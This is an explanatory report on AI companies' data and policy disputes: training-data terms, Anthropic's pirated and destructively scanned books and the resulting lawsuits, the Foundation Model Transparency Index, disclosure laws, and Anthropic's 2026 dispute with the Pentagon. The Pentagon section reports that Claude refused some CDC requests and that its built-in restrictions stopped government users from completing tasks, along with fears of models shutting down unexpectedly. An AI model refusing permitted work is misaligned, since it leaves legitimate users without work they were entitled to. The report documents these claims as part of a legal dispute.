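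Critics objected mainly to the design of the notice, which had a large button for accepting the new terms and a smaller switch, already on, that allowed training. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change publicly, asked existing users to choose and let them change their minds later, although opting out cannot remove data from a model that has already finished training. The change did not apply to businesses, schools and governments that used Claude under commercial terms, so they kept the default that consumers lost.

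In May 2024, Meta told Europeans that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. On June 14, Meta paused the plan in the European Union and Britain at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU. Meta did so reluctantly, criticising the delay as bad for European innovation.

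Meta resumed in Britain that autumn and began training on EU posts in late May 2025. It used adults' public posts and comments and people's exchanges with its AI assistant, but not their private messages with friends and family. The Irish regulator said Meta had agreed to clearer notices, a simpler objection form and a longer notice period, and asked the company to report later on how well the safeguards worked. A few days before the EU training began, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an emergency injunction. A year of pressure had improved the conditions for training on users' data but had not stopped it.

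These are the terms as the companies adopted them, and any of the four may have revised its wording since.

### What made the promises binding

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? | What would breaking it cost? | Can the company quietly withdraw it? | Does it exceed the law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind: independent reviewers | Yes, through their reports | Bad publicity | No, but it can withdraw it openly | Yes |
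| DeepMind: published contracts | Yes, apart from redactions | Bad publicity | Fairly easily, by not publishing the next one | Mostly |
| DeepMind: records kept apart from Google accounts | Hospitals can, to some extent | Breach of contract, where the contract covers it | Only the parts outside the contracts | Partly |
| Zoom and Adobe: no training on most customer content | Hardly | Lost customers, possible legal action | Not easily, now that users are watching | Probably, in the US |
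| Anthropic: consumers can opt out | Users can see the setting but not the training data | Lost users, possible legal action | It would have to change its published terms | Depends on the country |
| Meta: Europeans can object | Regulators can investigate | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover | No, because the law gives the right | Only in its details |

The promises that went furthest beyond the law had the weakest backing. DeepMind's panel is the clearest example. It did well at checking the company's work and went beyond what the law required, but it depended on DeepMind's concern for its reputation, which didn't protect it in a reorganisation. Meta's objection form is a smaller concession, but Meta can't abolish the legal right to object by reorganising.

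Terms of service are contracts, but the company writes them and usually reserves the right to change them. Still, in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false promise in a company's terms creates a legal risk that silence would not. In February 2024 the FTC warned that quietly or retroactively changing terms to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. Zoom had another reason to be careful, because a 2021 FTC order already barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices.

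These promises can still be enforced only if someone discovers a violation. Users can read Adobe's terms but can't inspect the data used to train its models. The main ways a violation would come to light seem to be a report from an employee or a demand for records from a regulator or court. Zoom and Adobe probably made their changes quickly to protect their reputations, since neither waited for a regulator, but a broken promise damages a company's reputation only if people learn about it.

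### Whether any promise reached the safety of AI models

None of these disputes over terms produced a new promise to test AI models for serious dangers. Users had asked for control over their content, and the companies responded with statements and settings about content. Anthropic gave safety as one reason for loosening its data limits in 2025, saying that chats could help it improve its systems for detecting harmful use. That may well be true, in which case someone who cares about both privacy and safety may have to choose between them.

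DeepMind's panel came closer, because it could investigate whatever it liked. Its experts studied how nurses and doctors might misuse Streams or start ignoring its alerts. They thought a yes/no button for clinicians to indicate whether they would see a patient could be ambiguous, and they welcomed its replacement with three clearer options. This was safety work on a medical app that contained no AI, which is very different from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But it shows that reviewers whom a company appoints amid worries about data can move on to safety if their brief is broad enough.

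## Books and training data: what AI companies chose not to disclose

Zoom's and Adobe's users objected to terms they could read, but authors had no such document for the books AI companies copied to train their models. Much of what authors now know about the copying comes from lawsuits. The fullest record concerns Anthropic, because a court refused to keep many of its internal papers sealed.

### Pirated books, then bought ones

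*Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic built its library. In January or February 2021, just after the company's founding, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, which contained 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, which shares books without permission. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, a similar source. The court found that the company knew the books were pirated. It could have bought books in many places but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

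Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licences, then let the conversations lapse. A deal was possible, since another large technology company soon signed a licence with a major publisher.

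Turvey's team instead bought millions of print books, many of them used, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reproduces a Washington Post extract from the internal plan, which named the work Project Panama and described it as an effort to "destructively scan" every book in the world. The plan included the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

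Anthropic announced neither the scanning nor the planning note. The public learned of the scanning from the court's order in June 2025, and of the planning note when the court unsealed more documents in January 2026.

### What the court allowed and what piracy cost

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Its main defence was fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. On June 23, 2025, the court ruled that training Claude on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one. But the court found that the company had no right to keep pirated books in a permanent library.

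Throwing away the paper was the part of Project Panama most likely to upset book lovers, but it helped Anthropic in court. Because Anthropic discarded the paper, scanning added no extra copies, and this was part of what made the project lawful.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated July 20. Anthropic downloaded far more copies, seven million, but the settlement is smaller partly because it includes only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. It pays about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. The legal maximum was $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion in total. Owners had filed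 claims for 91.3% of the works by April 2026. Several people have appealed against the settlement, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

The owners gave up claims over past copying, but not over Claude's output or anything Anthropic does on or after August 25, 2025, including any new book piracy.

The case gives other AI companies a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them, which would help authors. The evidence that Anthropic knew the books were pirated came largely from its own files and staff, so companies also have a reason to write less down. Their lawyers might reasonably recommend that too, although it would not help authors.

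### Why Anthropic kept quiet

The published sentence from the planning note gives no reason for the secrecy. Landymore, in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*, takes the secrecy as a sign that Anthropic expected people to be appalled by the destruction of books. An exhibit in the case titled "Email re PR Risk" offers some support for this, although the title doesn't show whether the risk concerned destroyed books, pirated books or something else. Anthropic's later statements also suggest that it takes the reaction seriously. In 2026 a spokesperson told Tom's Guide, for *Millions of books are reportedly being slaughtered to train AI*, that none of the company's programmes "buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books".

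Fear of lawsuits explains Anthropic's handling of the pirated books better. The company gives legal reasons in its own documents for its growing reluctance to train on them, and authors were already suing OpenAI by 2023. This explanation is weaker for Project Panama because it was the legally cautious alternative, though no court had yet ruled on this kind of scanning, and a publisher that heard about it might have sued.

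Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to keep Project Panama quiet. It had concluded that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. A competitor that learned of the plan could have copied it, and booksellers could have raised their prices.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's later *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) helps to test the commercial explanation. The judge went through the disputed documents passage by passage, weighing possible harm to Anthropic against the public's right to know. The court let Anthropic hide the prices and volumes of its book purchases and the detailed mix of text in its training data. It refused to let the company hide the total number of words used in training, which was in the trillions, or an employee's statement that books are better than web content. It also rejected heavy redactions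 to an internal paper on books, noting that the employee now swearing the paper was sensitive had once doubted there was "anything actionable" in it. The court said Anthropic had been given two chances to justify its redactions to another document and had failed both times.

Anthropic had real trade secrets, but it also tried to withhold much that was not secret enough to deserve protection. This doesn't prove that concern about public opinion was the reason. The court was judging the harm from disclosure in 2026, and some figures that were out of date by then would have been useful to a competitor in 2024. The court also complained that both sides had asked to seal too much, so some of the excess may have been lawyers' habit.

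During the lawsuit, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet of what was in its training data, then took it back in April 2025. The case was plainly one of its concerns, though it may have had others. Anthropic's *Motion to Redact Portions of the March 25, 2025 Hearing Transcript* (2025) gives a commercial reason for similar secrecy, which is to protect "highly confidential" business and technical information. Withholding the spreadsheet left gaps in the evidence, and the judge held them against Anthropic.

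Outsiders still can't easily check what Anthropic did with the pirated books. Anthropic told the court it never used LibGen to train a commercial model that earned revenue, and never used the Pirate Library Mirror to train any complete model. According to the fair-use order, it used parts of both collections to train various models. Both accounts could be accurate if those models were experiments, but an author has no way to find out whether they were.

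My reading of Project Panama would be wrong if it picked a single motive.

 The documents support competition at least as well as embarrassment, and a manager worried about either would have written the same sentence.

Similar buying elsewhere has also been discreet. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam or phishing'* (Sataua, 2026) describes an email asking a dealer in Haarlem to quote for 3,001 titles and shipping to China. The sender, from a company called 2077AI, didn't say in the email what the books were for. ISBNdb, a book-data company, advertised bulk purchases of up to a million books for AI labs, then removed the pages and said it had never launched the service.

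### Meta's worry about regulators

Filings in a separate lawsuit against Meta show a more direct connection between publicity and politics. Meta's staff discussed downloading LibGen by torrent, a file-sharing method in which people who download files often upload them to others too. One engineer wrote in 2023 that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right", and later warned the legal team that sharing pirated books might be unlawful.

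An internal email from December 2023 said Meta's AI team could use LibGen for its Llama 3 model after "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* describes this as his sign-off. The email listed the risks, including that media coverage "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators on these issues".

The email is the clearest sign in these cases that a company considered how the public would learn about its data. The concern was how regulators might respond to news coverage, so secrecy would have protected Meta's political influence as well as its image. But the email also listed legal risks, and it doesn't show which concern mattered most.

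By April 2024 Meta was preparing to download LibGen and other pirate collections. When one employee asked why the team was using servers rented from Amazon rather than Facebook's own, another replied, "Avoiding risk of tracing back". A copyright owner or a journalist would have been more likely than a competitor to trace the downloads, so the reply fits fear of lawsuits or publicity better than protection of a trade secret.

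In June 2025 a judge ruled for Meta over its use of books for training, because the authors suing it had not shown that its models could harm their sales. He let them pursue a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books, which Meta denies. OpenAI has also acknowledged downloading LibGen, but told a court that it deleted the files before releasing ChatGPT.

Documents like these give a lopsided view of the industry. Lawyers for the authors chose the most damaging passages. A company that nobody sued, or whose staff discussed these matters only by phone, would look better than it deserved.

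### How the Transparency Index scores companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader measure, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It scores companies on what they publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Each company can earn one point on each of 100 questions. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

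Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public information. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their reports, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. The method favours companies that cooperate. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they used the reports to publish new information.

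IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. Companies did especially badly on training data. They earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired it. Google and Meta earned 33% of those points, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Companies earned 15% of the points for describing the data's size, languages and other properties, and eight of the 13 earned none.

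### How much of the decline is real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (the paper's abstract gives 40). But the researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies. Comparing the same companies over time removes the effect of the changed list, but not of the changed questions.

| Companies compared | 2023 average | 2024 average | 2025 average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
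| All companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Nine in both the 2024 and 2025 editions | not applicable | about 55 | 49 |
| Six in every edition | 36 | about 53 | 43 |

The average score fell 17 points overall, but about ten points for the six companies in every edition and about six for the nine in the last two. Much of the overall decline came from changes in which companies were included. The four companies new to the Index in 2025 averaged 21.5, while the five that left had scored well above average in 2024.

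The new questions are harder to correct for. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made others stricter, so a company could have published as much as before and still lost points. The 2024 average may also make the industry look more transparent than it was, because companies wrote their own reports that year for the first time. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 questions as the first edition, but much of the improvement came from information that companies published in those reports.

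Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence than the averages. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024, 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. OpenAI previously named Microsoft as its provider of computing power, then stopped naming a provider. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Transparency therefore probably declined, but by less than the headline suggests.

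It is much less clear that anger over data caused the decline. If it had, companies would be expected to have cut disclosure most on inputs, meaning what went into their models. Meta lost eight points on inputs, eight on the model's use, and 13 on the model itself. Mistral, a French company, fits this explanation better, since 15 of the 37 points it lost were on inputs, where it now scores zero. The Index began in October 2023, after most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI, so it can't show how open companies were before then.

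The companies' stated reasons are mostly commercial. Anthropic says in its report that it withheld information on 27 questions to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property." Google cites trade secrets and the danger that someone who knows its data sources could tamper with them. A company is unlikely to admit that it fears the public, so these answers are weak evidence about whether public hostility played a part. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and the documents from Anthropic and Meta make that easy to believe.

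Some companies that are secretive about their training data are more open about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on the properties of their training data but earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% on measures to reduce them.

No 2026 edition of the Index appears to have come out by early December 2026. The previous one came out on December 9, 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

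### Whether large labs only want to avoid embarrassment

Wan and colleagues suggest that big AI companies try to avoid very low scores but gain little from high ones. Their evidence is that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46.

Amazon came last in 2023 with 12 points and reached 41 the next year, which supports the idea that low scores embarrass companies. But all six companies included in every edition improved that year, when they could write their own reports, and a company in last place has the most room to improve.

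Meta's record, by contrast, suggests that it was not determined to avoid embarrassment. It had the highest score in 2023, but its score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part in 2025, and the researchers did not score them. The researchers did score xAI, although it didn't take part either. Its score of 14 doesn't seem to have made it more willing to publish, since it was soon in court to avoid doing so.

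The burdens and risks of each disclosure explain the middling scores at least as well. Large companies can easily publish rules for users, which their lawyers want anyway, and Anthropic earned every available point for these. It earned none on computing power, where disclosure might help competitors. If other large labs weigh disclosures in a similar way, they will get similar scores whether or not they care about their rank.

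Some companies, such as IBM, gain from being open. IBM sells its models to businesses, which may face legal trouble over the training data, and its advertising contrasts its models with those "trained on pirated data". Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third, also sell mainly to businesses. The four companies in this group earned about five times as many points on inputs as the others. Distrust of the industry's data can therefore make openness profitable, though mainly for companies whose customers will check the data's origins.

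### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required training data disclosures since January 1, 2026. Companies that offer generative AI to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the company collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

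xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company says the law would destroy its trade secrets and violate its constitutional rights, including free speech. Critics reply that much of the material belongs to other people. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a policy group that supports the law, objects to xAI treating personal data and copyrighted works obtained from others as its own proprietary information.

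xAI's argument is stronger for a detailed recipe than for a summary. In the Anthropic case, the sealing order protected exact volumes and proportions but not the general fact that books were important. The legal questions differ, but that distinction suggests a company can describe its data in broad terms without giving competitors much.

On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed, and in May it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief defending the law on July 22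 (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in the year.

### Europe's summaries, and what forced disclosure has revealed

The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train general-purpose models, following a template from the EU's AI Office. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties starting a year later. It applies even to companies that refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, such as Meta. Wan and colleagues expected the requirement to raise scores in the next edition of their Index, and they matched some of their questions to the template to measure the effect.

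Neither law could have affected the 2025 scores much, so the Index can't yet show whether the summaries are informative. CAIDP says Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with California's law, but a company can comply without revealing much. It could truthfully say that its data included copyrighted books without naming any of them or mentioning that it had cut them up. That would give regulators and business customers some information, but it wouldn't tell a novelist whether the data included her book.

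So far, lawsuits have produced the clearest new information. They exposed the pirated libraries, Project Panama and Meta's concern about regulators, none of which the companies had volunteered. The Anthropic settlement also produced a list of individual books, and its administrator sent notices that reached likely owners of 99.5% of them. But this took two years and a case that could have cost Anthropic billions, and the list covered only the books in two pirated collections.

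## The dispute over using AI for surveillance

Anthropic kept quiet about how it got books, but in early 2026 it publicly defended another commitment about data. It refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a customer and opposed these limits.

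### Two limits in a military contract

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's rules for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

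The limit on surveillance is about data practices because it restricts what a customer may do with people's records. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record may reveal little, but AI could combine many of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for the whole population. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without people, though he thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence.

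Anthropic's commitment exceeded the legal minimum, and the Pentagon objected to it for that reason. Compliance was hard to check because Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts. It also couldn't block a forbidden use, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract. But after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, Anthropic could no longer withdraw the commitment quietly.

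Both limits predated the dispute, and Anthropic told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The case is therefore poor evidence that public hostility leads companies to make commitments, but it is more useful for judging whether public support helps a company keep them.

### The government's case

The government's main argument is that it, rather than an AI company, should decide how the military uses AI. Congress and the courts limit what the military may do, and voters can replace the politicians in charge of it, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Abiri's criticism of social media platforms supports this argument, since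 even a company with sensible rules has to justify being the one that makes them. People who admire a lab for refusing to help with surveillance might feel differently about one that refused to support a war they thought necessary.

There is also the practical problem of deciding what counts as "mass surveillance", possibly in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack might not have time to call.

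Officials also worried that Claude might refuse a task at a critical moment. In 2025 it had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, which the Pentagon took as a challenge to the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Even critics of the government's later actions, writing in Lawfare, accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's perspective.

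Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to DW. If so, Anthropic's limit was unnecessary, but the Pentagon would also have given up little by accepting it. The refusal makes more sense if officials feared the precedent, or if they defined surveillance more narrowly than Amodei did. Negotiators exchanged compromise wording, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the last version came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

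These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon might do so and offered to help it switch suppliers.

### The designation

Besides changing supplier, the government threatened Anthropic. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

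On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

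Hegseth used two laws that let the government exclude technology suppliers to prevent sabotage and similar threats. Companies can challenge decisions under one of these laws only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on the same day.

### Why two courts disagreed

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. In the government's records, no one had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the argument became public. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of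 Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The government's technical case had weakened by then. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but the company had no access to the model once it was on military systems. The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a new version before delivering it. Lin noted that this danger would have been the same if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose its supplier but could not impose such broad penalties on a critic.

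In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law on September 25, by two votes to one. The court accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted by Reuters. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

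The laws' wording explains part of the difference. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the appeals case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The second law is easier to apply to an American company that trains its model to refuse some tasks. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, when Congress's own words suggest that Congress had other threats in mind. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which the laws' wording can't explain.

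On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on the court's reversal of pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the appeals ruling stands.

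### OpenAI's agreement, before and after the backlash

OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified military work on the day Trump banned Anthropic. It published parts of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to some conditions. Critics thought the conditions left room for mass surveillance, and two days later OpenAI published stronger wording.

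| | Published February 28 | Added March 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main limit | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional use for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Personal data that the government buys | Not mentioned | Covered, if the tracking or monitoring is deliberate |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement, according to OpenAI |

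The second row matters most, because bought data was central to Amodei's argument. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* records that OpenAI staff at first insisted the original contract already ruled out analysing such data in bulk. But Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, acknowledged in a statement quoted by TechRadar that the first version had "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about legal forms of surveillance that AI might make possible.

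The new wording still has gaps. It bans "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon could argue that information about Americans gathered during a search for foreigners isn't covered. The ban also has to be "consistent with applicable laws", which a court might read as allowing any surveillance the law allows. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws even if they later become weaker, but that isn't clear from the published surveillance clauses.

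Outsiders can't settle these questions because OpenAI has not released the full contract. The San Antonio Observer reports that Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, said OpenAI had not published enough for anyone to verify its claims. The promise about intelligence agencies, for instance, doesn't appear in the clauses OpenAI released.

OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic was to notice a violation. It says it runs the models in the cloud behind its own safety filters, which it can update, and that some of its security-cleared staff are involved. OpenAI therefore apparently has more technical power to interfere with an operation than Anthropic had, even though the Pentagon said it feared such interference from a supplier. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more because the company accepted "all lawful purposes". If so, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's attitude rather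 than its technology, which is close to what Lin found.

Much less is known about what other labs accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had "never raised" its concerns, while OpenAI says that several frontier labs generally share its limits on surveillance and weapons. Both statements could be true if those labs have such limits but didn't raise them with the Pentagon.

### Who took Anthropic's side

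The public reaction seems to have affected OpenAI quickly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the new wording to "widespread backlash" over surveillance, although the two sides had not formally signed it by March 3. OpenAI and Google also faced pressure from their own staff. Townhall reports that almost 500 employees of the two companies signed an open letter. Employees of both later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so a few hundred unhappy employees may worry a lab more than a much larger number of unhappy customers.

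In the appeals case, fifteen outside briefs backed Anthropic and one, Thayer's, backed the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and the American Civil Liberties Union. But people who write legal briefs are not a representative sample of the public, and some had interests of their own. Trade associations, for example, feared that the government might treat their members as it had treated Anthropic.

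Anthropic may have had an easier task than most unpopular companies because the public also distrusted its opponent, the government. More Americans lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI than in companies' willingness to use it responsibly. But they may not trust Anthropic either, and someone could support its stand on surveillance while resenting its use of books.

### Whether public support made the promise affordable

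One interpretation of the dispute is that public support allows a company to keep a promise like Anthropic's, because the users, recruits and better reputation it gains make up for the customer it loses. The other is that a government can hurt a company more than public support helps it, so rivals learn not to make such promises.

The sums of money support the second reading. Anthropic told the court in California that the government's measures, if fully enforced, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is a litigant's forecast, and it includes the effect of the measures Lin struck down. If the loss were $2 billion, Anthropic would need more than eight million new subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year to replace it. A surge in downloads or a boycott of ChatGPT would help only if it led people to pay for Claude and keep paying.

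Businesses probably matter more to Anthropic than sympathetic individuals, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted the company, worried about the risk of being associated with it. Government lawyers later said the California designation would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But after the appeals ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

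Anthropic's useful technology seems to have protected the company at least as much as public support did. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with Amodei. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model. A lab with a weaker model would have had less bargaining power.

The lesson for rivals may depend on which court was right about the government's motive. If Lin was right, the government punished Anthropic for arguing in public, and a cautious rival would keep its limits private. If the appeals court was right, refusing a lawful use is enough to justify exclusion, and a rival would avoid promising anything stricter than the law.

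Days after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI asked for tighter limits on surveillance. The Pentagon agreed to them, but it had already said it had no interest in doing what they prohibit. Public pressure was enough to improve a promise that the government would tolerate, but it didn't prevent the government from punishing Anthropic for one it opposed.

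## Frontier safety policies from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the leading labs have tended to weaken their promises to pause while strengthening their promises to give outsiders access. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a new safety policy that no longer committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude that same day, but the timing was probably a coincidence, because Anthropic must have begun such a large rewrite well before the ultimatum. Later that year, Anthropic gave outside evaluators desks in its offices.

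### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model. The promises were to last until laws covered the same issues, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

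*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

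Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores may not mean that security was poor, because public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft. Some of the companies also do little model development of their own. The study therefore shows that outsiders couldn't confirm about half of what the companies had promised, not that the companies broke half their promises. Wang and colleagues also point out that public information doesn't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did.

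### Exceptions for reckless rivals

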